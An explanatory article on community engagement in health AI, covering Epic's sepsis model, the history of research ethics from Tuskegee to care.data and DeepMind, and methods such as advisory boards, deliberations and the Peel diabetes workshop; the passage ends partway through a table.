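# Community engagement and trust-building in the development of health AI

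## What is community engagement in health AI?

Community engagement in health AI is the practice of involving patients and the public in decisions about medical software that learns from data. Those who take part may be people whose records the software learned from, people whose care it affects, or both. Involvement can be as slight as a leaflet or as substantial as a seat on the committee that decides whether a hospital switches the software on. Public health agencies and clinical researchers worked with communities long before AI, and many writers on medical AI now urge developers to do the same. (American welfare policy uses the phrase for something unrelated: "community engagement requirements" are work requirements for people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes.)

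### A model and its patients

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American company whose record-keeping software runs in thousands of hospitals, offers a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic released a second version in 2022. Four large US health systems tuned it on the records of their own past inpatients before switching it on. It then recalculated the score every 15 minutes for every patient in the emergency department or on a ward. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using this version.

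*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 patient visits and stays at the four systems. With the threshold set so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, depending on the site. A lower threshold would catch more cases but raise more false alarms. Patients bear the consequences of both missed cases and false alarms, but a hospital can choose the threshold without consulting them.

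Clinicians do not usually discuss decision support tools with patients, even though the tools affect treatment, according to Mello, Char and Xu (2025) in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*. Patients also rarely learn that AI contributed to an ultrasound finding, according to *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*. Britain's National Health Service treats consent to AI in care as implied, and its collaborators may train models on patient data, according to *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*. US privacy rules generally let hospitals tune models on past patients' records without asking those patients.

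The number of people involved in this way is growing fast. Epic (2026) has trained a family of models named Curiosity on de-identified records (without names or other identifying details) from more than 300 million patients. Twenty healthcare organisations are checking Curiosity's predictions before Epic's planned release in March 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

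Many patients do not know whether AI is used in their care. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults. Sixteen percent said a provider had used AI in their care, 37% said none had, and 46% were not sure. Fifty-three percent felt they had little or no say over its use, and 63% wanted more. White respondents were more likely to report little or no say (60%) than Black (43%), Asian (42%) or Hispanic respondents (40%), which seems at odds with the common assumption that minority groups feel most excluded. The survey concerned people's say over AI in their own care, though, not whether they want their neighbourhood to help design it.

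### From purpose to deployment

Software of this kind learns from training data, usually records of past cases. A mathematical procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit what happened to those patients. Thedatasets can be very large. For example, in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, researchers trained models on 115 billion medical events from the records of 118 million people.

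Were, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models*, divide the life cycle of a health model into six steps: purpose, population, data, model development, validation and deployment. For the sepsis model, the purpose is to spot sepsis early. The population is everyone whose records train or test the model, and the data are those people's hospital records, including gaps and errors. Model development means choosing a type of model and fitting it to the data. The sepsis model is a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Validation means checking the model on patients whose records were not used to train it. Were and colleagues favour a silent trial at each new site, in which the model computes scores that staff do not see. Deployment means using the finished model in care.

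Developers may return to an earlier step, for example by going back to the data after a poor validation result. *Principles and Practices of Community Engagement in AI for Population Health* (Abejirinde, Itanyi and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar life cycle as a circle of five stages, in which evaluation of a working model feeds into its next version.

A community's contribution depends heavily on the stage of development. While the system's purpose is still open, patients can argue that the hospital should predict something else or spend the money on nurses instead. By validation, the problem and most of the design are settled, but patients can still influence thresholds, safeguards and whether to go ahead.

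The scheme works poorly for models without a single purpose. Epic intends Curiosity to forecast hospital readmission, stroke and other outcomes. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on many kinds of text before a company adapts them to medicine or a parent asks them about a rash, so their developers have no list of affected patients to approach.

### What counts as a community

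A community here is a set of people who share a place, ancestry, illness, culture or institution and have a common interest in a project. They need not have leaders or ever meet. The definition has to be loose to cover the groups that health models affect, but this causes problems because some of these groups cannot answer a developer's question.

A racial category is not the same as a community. Were and colleagues treat race as a social construct whose categories differ between countries and change over time. In 2024 the US Office of Management and Budget, which sets the categories for federal statistics, added "Middle Eastern or North African"; the earlier standard had counted the same people as White. When Wong and colleagues checked the sepsis model for racial gaps, they found none beyond those explained by differing rates of sepsis. But their category "other" combined American Indian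 and Alaska Native patients with Asian Indian, Middle Eastern, multiracial and Pacific Islander patients. That group could not be brought together as a community, and a check on its average could easily miss a problem particular to one part of it.

A community defined by where people live is easier to approach. Peel region, next to Toronto, has a high rate of type 2 diabetes, and the rate of new diabetes cases there rose 182% within two decades, so residents have a shared stake in preventing it. Developers also know whom to contact, because Peel has a public health department, faith organisations and community health ambassadors, who do health promotion work among people whom clinics struggle to reach. But participants in a workshop that Abejirinde and colleagues ran there pointed out that it may be hard to show that an AI tool is useful to a community whose members hold different values.

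People with diabetes form a community of illness. They may live far apart and have little else in common, but they know what it is like to manage the disease, and most developers do not. Researchers often find them through patient organisations or hospital panels. Abejirinde and colleagues, for example, found people through a large hospital system's unit for patient and family partners, so they met people who had already volunteered to advise a hospital.

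Unlike any of these groups, a tribal nation has a government. The Navajo Nation has a president, an elected council and courts, and its government can sign an agreement with a university or refuse one. A tribal nation's own law determines who its citizens are. An American Indian patient in the sepsis data may or may not be a citizen of such a nation, and a researcher cannot tell from the label "other".

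### Being in the data, being in a trial and being in the room

Including a group's records in a dataset does not amount to engaging the group, even when the records represent it well. The Peel workshop was part of a Canadian project, AI for Diabetes Prediction and Prevention. The project's researchers had already built two models from routine health records in one province, and the models' risk estimates were about equally reliable across sex, ethnicity, immigration status and material deprivation. This is inclusion in the technical sense, but Abejirinde and colleagues acknowledge that patients and community partners had no part in choosing the problem or developing the models. Their involvement began when the team turned to deployment.

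Recruiting people as trial subjects is not engagement either. Engaged people help to settle the research question and method, whereas trial subjects receive a treatment or test and supply the results after researchers have settled both. This distinction can affect ethics review. A hospital ethics board ruled that the Peel workshop did not count as research on human participants. The team still told people beforehand that it would take anonymous notes, let them opt out, and gave each patient, caregiver and community representative a gift card worth 150 Canadian dollars. The same person can have records in the training data, take part in a trial and sit on an advisory group.

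Little has been published on community engagement in health AI. Abejirinde and colleagues cite a review of AI in health care that searched 10,880 papers and found 21 that mentioned community involvement at any stage. The 10,880 papers are search results, not AI projects, so the share of projects that involve communities could be quite different. Some teams also involve communities but don't publish anything about it.

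### Levels of participation

The term "engagement" covers very different amounts of community influence. Most of the guidance that Abejirinde and colleagues collected relies on a five-level scale from the International Association for Public Participation. The sepsis examples below are hypothetical.

| Level | What the project team does | What it might mean for a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Tells patients and community organisations about the project, its benefits and its risks | The hospital posts a notice that software scores every patient |
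| Consult | Asks for their views on whether the project is feasible and useful | The hospital surveys patients on how many false alarms they would accept |
| Involve | Works with them to consider and address their concerns | Patients who fear needless antibiotics meet the staff, who add a nurse's check before treatment |
| Collaborate | Makes decisions together with them | Patients have votes on the committee that sets the threshold |
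| Empower | Lets them lead on priorities and decisions | A community body decides whether the hospital uses the model at all |

The important difference is between "involve" and "collaborate", because below "collaborate" the project team can listen carefully and still do as it likes. A project can move between levels, and Abejirinde and colleagues argue that any level can suit any stage of the life cycle. Participants in Peel agreed, and added that the right starting point depends on what earlier projects and relationships have made possible.

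Labels for engagement can overstate how much influence participants had. Abejirinde and colleagues place their workshop mainly at "involve" and "collaborate" because participants chose which principles should guide engagement. Of the 30 people who attended, eight were patients, caregivers or representatives of community organisations, 12 belonged to the project team and three to its funder. Twenty-three people voted on the principles, so at least 15 of the voters were professionals of some kind. Patients shared in the decision, but they did not have enough votes to decide it on their own.

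### The proposal of Were and colleagues

Were and colleagues' paper is mainly about how developers should handle race in health models, but a short passage ties engagement to consent, benefit, trust and race. They hold that people whose data train a model, and people on whom a hospital uses it, have a stake in it because they carry its risks and receive its benefits. Because the public understands little about such models, they say developers should engage communities before, during and after implementation, in ways that build trust. For groups less familiar with the tools, they suggest choosing appropriate representatives to give the group a voice, "akin to what is done in some consent scenarios". They expect engagement to increase the benefits to both sides and to reduce risks that fall more heavily on particular racial groups. They also want to teach communities enough about AI to make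 informed contributions and point out where a model does not fit them.

These steps are recommendations from a perspective paper by twelve specialists in fields that include medicine, computer science and law. They tested none of the steps, and they write that their framework still needs real case studies. They also concede that nobody yet has a systematic way to rank the needs of different groups, which matters when two communities want different things from the same model.

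The passage makes several claims, any of which could be true while the others are false. One is about giving communities a voice. Community representatives take part on a community's behalf and may be elected, nominated, recruited or drawn by lot. Some sit on a community advisory board, a standing group that advises researchers but usually has no power to decide. Others join a deliberation, in which lay people hear a briefing, question experts, discuss the matter and give a considered judgement. Either gives the community a voice only if the people in it can speak for more than themselves and the project can still change in response.

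Informed consent is one person's free and informed agreement to treatment or research. Community consent is agreement by a body entitled to decide for a community, such as a tribal government. Community consultation means seeking a community's views without being bound by them. A representative chosen by a developer can take part in a consultation, but it is much less clear whether that person can consent on other people's behalf. Were and colleagues do not specify which consent scenarios they mean, though the works they cite at that point include one on HIV prevention trials.

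Mutual benefit means that the developer and the community are both better off than they would be without the arrangement. Benefit sharing, a narrower idea, means returning part of the gains from research to those who made it possible. Patients who are treated earlier for sepsis because of a model benefit from it, even if they receive none of the developer's income.

Trust is willingness to rely on someone, and trustworthiness is deserving that reliance. Skilful outreach could raise trust in a poor model, and people can distrust a sound model because of mistreatment that long predates AI. Trust ranked first in the Peel vote on what participants valued in engagement, but nobody there measured whether engagement produces trust.

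Disproportionate risk is a higher chance or severity of harm for one group than for others. Reducing it takes more steps than achieving the other goals of engagement. Someone has to notice the problem and raise it, the developers have to be able to correct it, and the correction has to reach the wards where the model runs. A group could have a voice, agree to the project, benefit from it and trust the hospital while the model still missed more of its sick members than of any other group's.

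## Where does the practice come from?

Researchers and officials adopted consent forms, advisory boards and research partnerships after public disputes over how they had treated people, and each practice was a response to a particular complaint. Hardly any of those complaints concerned software that learns from millions of records, so some of the practices suit health AI better than others.

### The Tuskegee study and individual consent

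In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study of untreated syphilis among Black men in Macon County, Alabama, working with the Tuskegee Institute, a Black college. The study enrolled 600 men, 399 of whom had syphilis, according to *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline* from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Researchers told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", a local term for several ailments, and gave them free examinations, meals and burial insurance. The researchers did not ask for informed consent. Penicillin was the treatment of choice by 1943, but they never offered it to the men, and they kept observing them until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972.

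A lawsuit over the Tuskegee syphilis study ended in a $10 million settlement in 1974. That year Congress also passed the National Research Act, which tightened oversight of studies on people, as Fikes writes in *Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment (1932-1972)*. The scandal also led to the Belmont Report, a federal statement of research ethics. Under the rules that followed, researchers must generally get each subject's informed consent and an ethics board's approval.

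These rules gave individuals the right to know what a study involved and to refuse. They gave communities no role, but Tuskegee suggests that community involvement would not have been enough. *Community-Based Participatory Research for Health* (Wallerstein, Duran and colleagues, 2018) quotes a passage by Stephen Thomas and Sandra Quinn on how the Public Health Service enlisted Black church leaders, elders and plantation owners to encourage men to take part. Local people knew about the study but thought it was a government health care programme, according to CDC's *About The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee*. The county health department and the Tuskegee Institute also knew about it. Local support helped the researchers find the men and keep them in the study, but it did not protect them.

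The new protections also excluded people. In *Impure Science* (1996), the sociologist Steven Epstein describes how researchers came to see experiments as something vulnerable groups needed protection from. Until 1986 they routinely barred women "of childbearing age" from trials, whether or not the women meant to have children. Children with AIDS did not get wide access to AZT, the first drug approved to treat HIV, until more than three years after adults did.

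### AIDS activists and the trial committees

The Tuskegee men had been in a study without knowing what it was, whereas many people with AIDS in the 1980s complained that they could not get into trials, which were often the only way to get a new drug. People with AIDS had claimed a part in decisions about their illness as early as 1983 in the Denver Principles, a statement that *Community engagement group model in basic and biomedical research* treats as the first account of patient involvement in HIV research.

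By the end of the decade, the main American trials ran through the AIDS Clinical Trials Group (ACTG), a network funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Black and Latino people made up 42% of adult AIDS patients in the US but 20% of the network's trial subjects. For people who injected drugs, the figures were 28% and 11%. Some of the gap came from standard entry rules. One excluded anyone with raised liver enzymes, which ruled out many people with haemophilia. Epstein credits a haemophilia activist with fighting to loosen it.

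Activists in the protest group ACT UP taught themselves trial design so that they could argue about such rules. They also attacked the choice of drugs to test. Mark Harrington, one of the best informed, complained that virologists dominated the ACTG's executive committee and spent most of the money on large trials of antiviral drugs, leaving too little for studies of the infections that AIDS patients catch.

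In late 1989, members of ACT UP's New York chapter walked uninvited into a meeting of the AIDS Clinical Trials Group (ACTG), a research network. Officials offered them an advisory group that would meet with the network every quarter, but the activists insisted on seats and votes on the committees themselves. On 21 May 1990, about a thousand people demonstrated at the NIH campus, and police arrested 82 of them. Anthony Fauci, who ran the institute in charge of the trials, overrode reluctant researchers and opened all the network's meetings. He also gave 22 community representatives regular places on its committees, including the executive committee.

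Scientific opinion was also shifting. In October 1990 a group of prominent statisticians, writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, called for broader entry criteria and for patients' organisations to help plan trials. Epstein points out that few of these ideas were new and that cancer researchers already followed many of them, but the activists made them normal in AIDS research.

The seats served some activists better than others. The 22 representatives came from groups that included gay men, racial minorities, women, people who injected drugs and people with haemophilia, and Epstein calls their meetings the first place where activists from all these groups discussed treatment together. They soon quarrelled over what to discuss. The experienced activists, many of them white gay men, wanted to talk about the science of trials and urged newcomers to "get up to speed". Many of the newcomers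 cared more about issues outside the network's remit, such as how poor patients would pay for care. By then the leading activists had become experts of a sort, and the divide between experts and lay people had reappeared inside the movement.

The group of 22 became the model for the community advisory board. *Recommendations for Community Engagement in HIV/AIDS Research* (Community Partners, 2014), a guide by community representatives in the NIH networks, traces the boards to 1990 and reports that by 1996 every trial site needed one to get funding. Network-level boards still help set research priorities, but a site's board has a smaller role. It hears about a planned study, advises on whether the study will work locally, and passes information between researchers and the community. The activists of 1990 had fought for more than this, wanting a say in which drugs the government tested. *A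 place at the table*, a study of board members' experiences, reports that researchers sometimes involve community members only to help recruit participants.

Boards in American cities also did little for people elsewhere. In the mid-2000s, trials in Cameroon and Cambodia of drugs to prevent HIV infection closed early after researchers had failed to engage the affected communities. UNAIDS, the World Health Organization and the advocacy group AVAC responded with guidelines called Good Participatory Practice, which cover both the design and conduct of trials.

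### Community-based participatory research

Residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods complained that academics collected data and left without reporting back, a practice known as "helicopter" research. Some public health researchers responded with an approach now called community-based participatory research, in which residents and researchers run a study together. Wallerstein and colleagues trace it to two sources. The first is "action research", a repeating cycle of fact-finding, action and reflection that the psychologist Kurt Lewin proposed in the 1940s. The second is the participatory research of the 1970s, which the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire and liberation movements in Asia, Africa and Latin America gave a more openly political purpose.

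Barbara Israel and three colleagues at the University of Michigan drew eight principles from this work in 1998. UC ANR's *Introduction to Community-Based Research*, a University of California primer, reprints them with a summary. In plain terms:

1. Researchers work with groups whose members feel they belong together, which a city's residents may not.
2. The project builds on what the community already has, such as skills, friendships and churches.
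3. All partners share control of every phase, from defining the problem to using the results.
4. The research feeds into action, and every partner should benefit.
5. Partners learn from each other and pay attention to inequalities, including those between themselves.
6. The work goes in cycles, with findings leading to action and new questions.
7. Health means well-being as well as the absence of disease, and social and economic conditions count among its causes.
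8. Everyone involved gets the findings in language they understand, and researchers consult participants before publishing.

Israel and colleagues present each principle as a goal that projects reach to varying degrees. They report that trust takes a long time to build, and that universities usually hold the money, so payments to community partners can be slow and feel disrespectful. Academics also risk missing promotion when a partnership delays their publications. Israel and colleagues question whether sharing control of everything is worthwhile, since residents' time may be better spent interpreting results than learning to analyse data. An AI project would face a similar decision about how much machine learning to teach its patient advisers.

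One NIH institute began funding participatory research in 1995, and others followed. This success also drew criticism. *Reintroducing community health psychology* (2026) reports that critics think governments and private institutions have adopted the method but dropped its radical aims. Wallerstein and colleagues cite a related worry that some researchers use engagement mainly to recruit minority patients into trials they have already designed.

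The principles assume that researchers and residents choose a question and then collect data to answer it. Hospital records are collected before the question is chosen, sometimes decades before, and the patients may never learn what it was. Indigenous researchers came closest to addressing this problem by adding that a tribal nation may control research on its people, require the return of data and approve publications. The Havasupai Tribe's dispute with a university over blood samples made this concern about control over research widely known.

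### Care.data

In England, the argument over records became public. The government had created a body with the power to collect patients' data from general practices, the family doctors' surgeries where most English patients have their main medical record. A programme called care.data was to extract the data every month for uses ranging from planning services to research. One of its six official aims was economic growth. It would include patients' records unless the patients opted out.

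The National Health Service (NHS) announced care.data, a scheme for sharing patient records, with a leaflet to 26.5 million households, according to *Liminality and the Limits of Law in Health Research Regulation*. The leaflet mentioned care.data by name only in a pointer to a website. Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015) point out in *The social licence for research* that it described the benefits of sharing records but not the risks, and that it came without an opt-out form. It was also addressed to households, so it was easy to mistake for junk mail. Family doctors, their professional bodies and patient groups objected within weeks, and in February 2014 the NHS suspended the programme for six months. NHS England (2014) accepted that patients needed more time to learn about the scheme and their right to object.

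Care.data never recovered, and NHS England's *Important information on data sharing opt out* (2015) reported that it had still collected no data from general practices. More than a million people opted out, according to ITPro's *NHS axes care.data scheme*. The NHS closed the programme on 6 July 2016, the day Fiona Caldicott, the national data guardian, published a review of data security and consent, according to Digital Health's *Care.data dumped after Caldicott review* (2016).

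Parliament had authorised care.data, and Carter and colleagues regard it as lawful, but they argue that it lacked a "social licence", meaning public acceptance beyond legal permission. People tell their doctor things in confidence, and they cooperate with research when they believe that it is voluntary, serves the public and will not exploit them. Care.data gave them little reason to believe any of that, especially because companies might use the data. Carter and colleagues contrast it with Scotland, where researchers and officials worked within existing law and based their rules for linking records on public engagement exercises. The comparison suggests that engagement matters, though the two schemes also differed in other ways.

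Caldicott's review found support for using records to improve the NHS and recommended a new opt-out. The opt-out let patients leave but gave those who stayed no say over which companies received the data or what those companies did with it.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In July 2015, while care.data was still on hold, clinicians at the Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust in London approached the Google-owned AI company DeepMind about building software with the Trust's data. The two organisations signed an agreement on 29 September, and the Trust began sending identifiable records on 18 November (Powles and Hodson, 2017, *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*). The records covered more than five years of admissions, including blood tests and diagnoses, and nobody told the patients. DeepMind announced the project in February 2016 without mentioning the scale of the transfer,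 which *New Scientist* revealed on 29 April.

The product was Streams, a phone app that alerts staff when a blood test suggests acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. DeepMind maintained that Streams used a standard NHS formula and no machine learning, so strictly speaking the dispute was about an AI company rather than an AI model. But the agreement allowed much wider uses, including decision support for other illnesses, and did not rule out AI.

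The Royal Free relied on implied consent, which lets a hospital share records with those directly caring for a patient. Powles and Hodson doubted that this covered the whole dataset. By the Trust's figure, kidney injury affects about one in six inpatients, and the records included people who had never had the relevant blood test and people who had left hospital years before. The Trust's position is that it shared the data only to test the app's safety, as Taylor and Wilson (2020) acknowledge in a correction to *Reasonable Expectations of Privacy and Disclosure of Health Data*.

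On 3 July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the Trust had broken the Data Protection Act by sharing the records of about 1.6 million patients. Patients "would not have reasonably expected" this use of their information, the Commissioner said in the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017). The ICO did not rule against DeepMind; the Trust had kept legal control of the data. It asked the Trust to establish a legal basis for the project, explain how it would respect confidentiality in future trials, assess the effects on privacy and commission an audit. It did not ask the Trust to consult patients about whether the project should go ahead.

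In DeepMind's apology, *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) admitted that the company had built technology for clinicians without thinking of it as something patients and the public should shape. "We got that wrong," they wrote. By then DeepMind had published its later NHS contracts, drawn up a patient engagement strategy, held an open event and invited nine independent reviewers to scrutinise its health work. These were real changes, but the company chose the reviewers and could decide what to do with their advice.

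The ICO was satisfied by 2019. In its *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019), it accepted that safety testing had required large volumes of data, which weakens the charge that the transfer was excessive. It still disagreed with the Trust's audit on confidentiality, because the audit had focused on the clinician's conscience and the ICO thought the patient's expectations mattered more. The patients received no compensation. One patient, Andrew Prismall, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all of them, about 1.6 million people, but the Court of Appeal ruled against him on 11 December 2024. Pitt-Payne and Kosmin (2024) expect the judgment to affect later mass privacy claims.

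### Racial bias and the calls for engagement in AI

The British disputes were about permission. A different worry, that a model might work worse for some patients than for others, became prominent in October 2019, when Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on software that American health systems used to pick patients for extra help. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care and treated low cost as a sign of low need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

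Calls for engagement in data-driven medicine grew over the next few years, though not all came from this finding. *The social licence for data-intensive health research* (2021) started from care.data and argued that the public should help create such research, but it did not deal specifically with AI or race. Were and colleagues brought the two concerns together in 2025. That year, Abejirinde and colleagues asked AI teams to involve communities throughout a tool's life, much as participatory researchers had asked of public health studies.

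Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the software's scores with patients' medical records. A typical advisory board has no such access, and a patient who missed out on extra help could not have known why. Patients might have been better able to spot the problem at the design stage. Someone who had gone without treatment because of its cost, or because the nearest clinic was too far away, could have told the developers that low spending is an unreliable sign of good health.

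## How are communities involved while a tool is being built?

Researchers use five main methods to involve patients and the public while building a tool: open listening sessions, panels that vote on principles, advisory boards, deliberations and design workshops. All five can produce useful advice about health AI in general, but cases where the advice changed a particular model are much harder to find.

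### Listening sessions

AIM-AHEAD, an American consortium that promotes health equity and a wider mix of researchers in AI, ran six online listening sessions over three days in February 2022. A listening session is an open meeting where the organisers ask broad questions and record the answers. NIH launched AIM-AHEAD in 2021, and the programme pays for training, computing and research, often at institutions that rarely win NIH grants.

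*Community perspectives on AI/ML and health equity* (Vishwanatha, Christian and colleagues, 2023) describes a series of discussion sessions advertised on social media and through email lists. The organisers registered 977 people, of whom 557 attended. They held one session each for universities, other research consortia, industry, health care, and community organisations such as faith and advocacy groups, plus a general session for people who fitted none of these. Participants chose their own session. Registrants received a pamphlet explaining AI and the terms they might hear. Three moderators asked a list of questions, and people answered aloud or typed comments that others could vote up.

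Researchers sorted the transcripts and comments into six themes. Attendees wanted stories that would explain to the public what AI could do for health equity. They advised researchers to build trust through existing relationships, and they wanted diverse communities involved at every step. The consortium planned to use these answers to guide its activities, which counts as consultation on the five-level scale. The sessions dealt with the consortium's priorities, so attendees had no particular model to criticise.

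AIM-AHEAD is still running, but NIH now describes it differently. In NIH's *AIM-AHEAD Council of Councils Working Group* (2025), a group of outside reviewers and officials described its purpose as improving "the health of all Americans", although one of the programme's three goals still mentions disparities. Its biggest activity has been training, which had reached 387 researchers and clinicians. Gregurick (2025), an NIH official who helped lead the review, listed 38 regional pilot projects and four public-private partnerships under stakeholder engagement.

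NIH's reviewers complained mainly about the lack of time. Awards lasted a year, and the programme typically spent the first four months planning, recruiting and reviewing applications. That left trainees eight months to get ethics approval, gain access to data and do the work. The reviewers recommended awards of about three years, partly so that projects would have time to build trust. They also wanted local "ambassadors" to explain AI in their own communities.

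Funding has continued since then, with AIM-AHEAD making 77 awards in its fourth funding year. Its *Call for Proposals* offered up to $800,000 each to about eight projects running from September 2025 to September 2027. The scheme's stated goals include supporting teams that work with community stakeholders.

### Panels that vote on principles

AIM-AHEAD also asked an ethics and equity workgroup to develop rules for how its researchers should treat communities. The workgroup used a modified Delphi method. In a standard Delphi exercise, experts answer the same questions in several rounds, usually anonymously, and see a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. This is meant to help them reach agreement without letting the most senior or loudest person decide.

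This group met weekly in its first year and every two weeks in its second, according to *Developing Ethics and Equity Principles, Terms, and Engagement Tools* (Hendricks-Sturrup, 2023). Members read earlier work on ethics and equity, proposed principles and argued about the wording. For a glossary, they considered 28 terms and used two rounds of ranking and polling to help cut them to 12. Researchers on the programme's pilot projects commented on drafts.

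The group agreed on five principles: build trust with communities; design and implement AI with intention; "cocreate, do not dictate"; build capacity; and reset the rules. Each comes with more specific advice. For example, researchers should disclose who sponsors a project and who stands to benefit, and they should not use computation as a substitute for data they could get only by engaging a community properly.

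The panel had 51 members and three co-chairs in its first year, and about 40 members in its second. They were investigators and fellows from the consortium, so the agreement not to dictate to communities was among researchers. Many had relevant expertise, including in community engagement, and they wrote an interview guide for asking other people about the principles. Hendricks-Sturrup acknowledges that the principles need more testing with stakeholders. But the panel had no lay members, and its rounds of voting could only show what its own members agreed on.

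### An advisory board whose views become data

An advisory board can sit much closer to a model. HoPeNET, a partnership between Howard University and NIH, planned to build a machine learning tool out of what its board members said. The tool would predict the barriers that keep Black Americans out of clinical trials, so that researchers could change how they recruit. Farmer, Osei Baah and colleagues (2022) set out the plan in *Use of a community advisory board to build equitable algorithms*. It had four steps over 24 months:

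1. Recruit 25 community partners and 25 investigators, then survey and interview them about trials.
2. Hold three workshops, one for community members, one for investigators and one for both. People draw maps of what leads to what in decisions about joining a trial. The research team merges the maps, and the joint workshop checks the result.
3. Run a year of two-hour board meetings. Researchers present studies, and the board advises them on how to engage Black participants. Halfway through, the board revises the map.
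4. Spend six months turning the map, the survey answers and the interviews into inputs for the tool.

The separate workshops are a sensible precaution, since residents may speak less freely in front of investigators. The team also planned to train "ambassadors" from both groups to lead the meetings. The plan gives community members more direct influence over the software than a listening session would, because the software uses the factors they name.

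Farmer and colleagues planned to include 56 participants, six of them guest presenters, and a model trained on so few people can easily learn patterns peculiar to them and fail on everyone else. The researchers had also settled the tool's purpose before recruiting the board, so members could influence what went into it but had no say in whether Black communities needed one. The paper is a protocol, a plan written before the results are in, so it cannot show whether the method works.

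### Deliberations

Listening sessions collect the opinions that people arrive with. In a deliberation, the organisers teach first and ask afterwards.

Researchers at the University of Michigan held five online deliberations on AI in health care with 159 people from African American, Middle Eastern and North African, and rural communities. Community health organisations helped recruit them. According to the university's *Community Engagement*, participants received a booklet and heard experts explain AI, its medical uses, and the related ethics and policies. They then split into groups of five to seven, each with a trained facilitator, to discuss their hopes and concerns. The researchers surveyed participants before and after the session to measure what they had learned.

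Participants also designed a label meant to tell patients about an AI tool that would be used in their care. The researchers later invited them back to an online town hall to comment on the label and say whether their views had changed. Some had since discussed AI with friends, family and their doctors, and participants called for policy on its use. A label could help the many patients who do not know whether AI is used in their care, but it would not change how the tool works.

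In a citizens' jury, organisers try to assemble a small group that resembles the whole population to deliberate on an issue. Sullivan and Pointon (2024) discuss an Australian example in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an editorial in the *Medical Journal of Australia*. Its 30 jurors agreed on 15 recommendations in ten categories, including rigorous evaluation, fairness, patients' rights, training for clinicians and community involvement. They welcomed AI as a way to ease problems in the health system, provided these safeguards came with it, and wanted an independent national charter for AI in health.

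Juries are slow and expensive to run, and Sullivan and Pointon note that they attract people who have the time and feel comfortable taking part. They add that a jury can do good work in a single day if the organisers define the question well. The Australian jury considered health AI as a whole, but a hospital could ask a one-day jury a much narrower question, such as where to set the threshold for a sepsis alert.

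### Design workshops

In design workshops, a small group reacts to examples of technology and thinks about what it should do. *Promise or Peril?* (Parker, Vardoulakis and Harrington, 2026) describes a series that Google researchers ran in June and July 2024 for 18 Black adults in a city in the south-eastern US. The researchers recruited from people who had already agreed to hear about Google's studies. Participants had to be interested in racial equity in health and have either some familiarity with AI or experience of health work. Of the 147 people who responded, 47 were eligible, and the researchers chose 18 who varied in age, gender, sexual orientation, health care background and familiarity with AI.

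Each participant completed a survey and then attended three workshops about two weeks apart, in groups of up to six. At the first, the researchers explained health equity, AI and machine learning, and showed videos of two tools: a chatbot that people could text about their feelings, and a tool that used facial analysis to judge how much pain a patient was in. The researchers chose these because Black Americans receive worse care for both mental health and pain. At the second workshop, participants went through the group's survey results and put stickers on the ones that encouraged, concerned, surprised or confused them. The third covered other subjects, including how developers should involve Black communities in design.

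The approach drew out more than a survey would have. Participants thought AI could offer a second opinion and so bring some fairness to an unjust health system, and Parker and colleagues suggest that designers think of health AI as "armor" against biased care. But participants also thought bias in the tools was inevitable and pointed out that patients would still have to trust doctors to use the tools fairly. They were more enthusiastic about AI than adults in a national survey, which may be partly because they had signed up for Google research and were already interested in the subject.

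The result was a set of ideas for future designers. Parker and colleagues recognise that communities, companies, health care providers and academics would have to work together to turn these ideas into changes in real products.

### The Canadian diabetes project, step by step

The diabetes project team in Peel combined several of these methods, and Abejirinde and colleagues describe each step in enough detail to trace its results.

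The project had two existing models, one that predicts who will develop type 2 diabetes and one that predicts complications of the disease. In 2023 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) funded the team to put both into use across a population. The plan included a set of rules for responsible use and a dashboard showing levels of diabetes risk. The team first consulted policymakers, health organisations and care providers, according to CIFAR's *The value of community engagement in AI deployment* (2025). Few patients or community representatives came to the opening meeting in November 2023, so the researchers looked for more.

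They also searched a medical database for advice on engagement. They kept six of 27 papers, not all of them about AI. One dealt with banks of genetic samples in Africa, and others covered digital health generally. The closest to the team's own situation was *Exploring patient perspectives on how they can and should be engaged*, in which Adus, Macklin and Pinto (2023) held online focus groups with 30 Canadian patients who had first taken a half-hour course on AI. The patients wanted to help choose the problem. One explained that researchers and providers look for more efficient ways to deliver care, while a patient given the best prescription may be wondering whether they can afford it.

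The team drew ten principles from the six papers: trust, power-sharing, empowerment, value alignment, equity, codesign, transparency, education, early engagement and accountability. It presented them at a 90-minute workshop in May 2024, after three online briefings for the patients and caregivers. The facilitators adapted the nominal group technique, in which people write down their ideas in silence and then take turns speaking. This makes it harder for a senior doctor to steer the discussion. The facilitators asked questions such as "Who is the community?" and invited people to add principles, but nobody did. Participants decided that other principles already covered education and early engagement, and 23 of them ranked their top six. They then walked around the room, adding notes on how to put each principle into practice.

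| Rank | Principle | What participants asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trust | Work with people whom residents already trust, and communicate honestly and repeatedly |
| 2 | Equity | Include a diverse range of people in running the project as well as in design |
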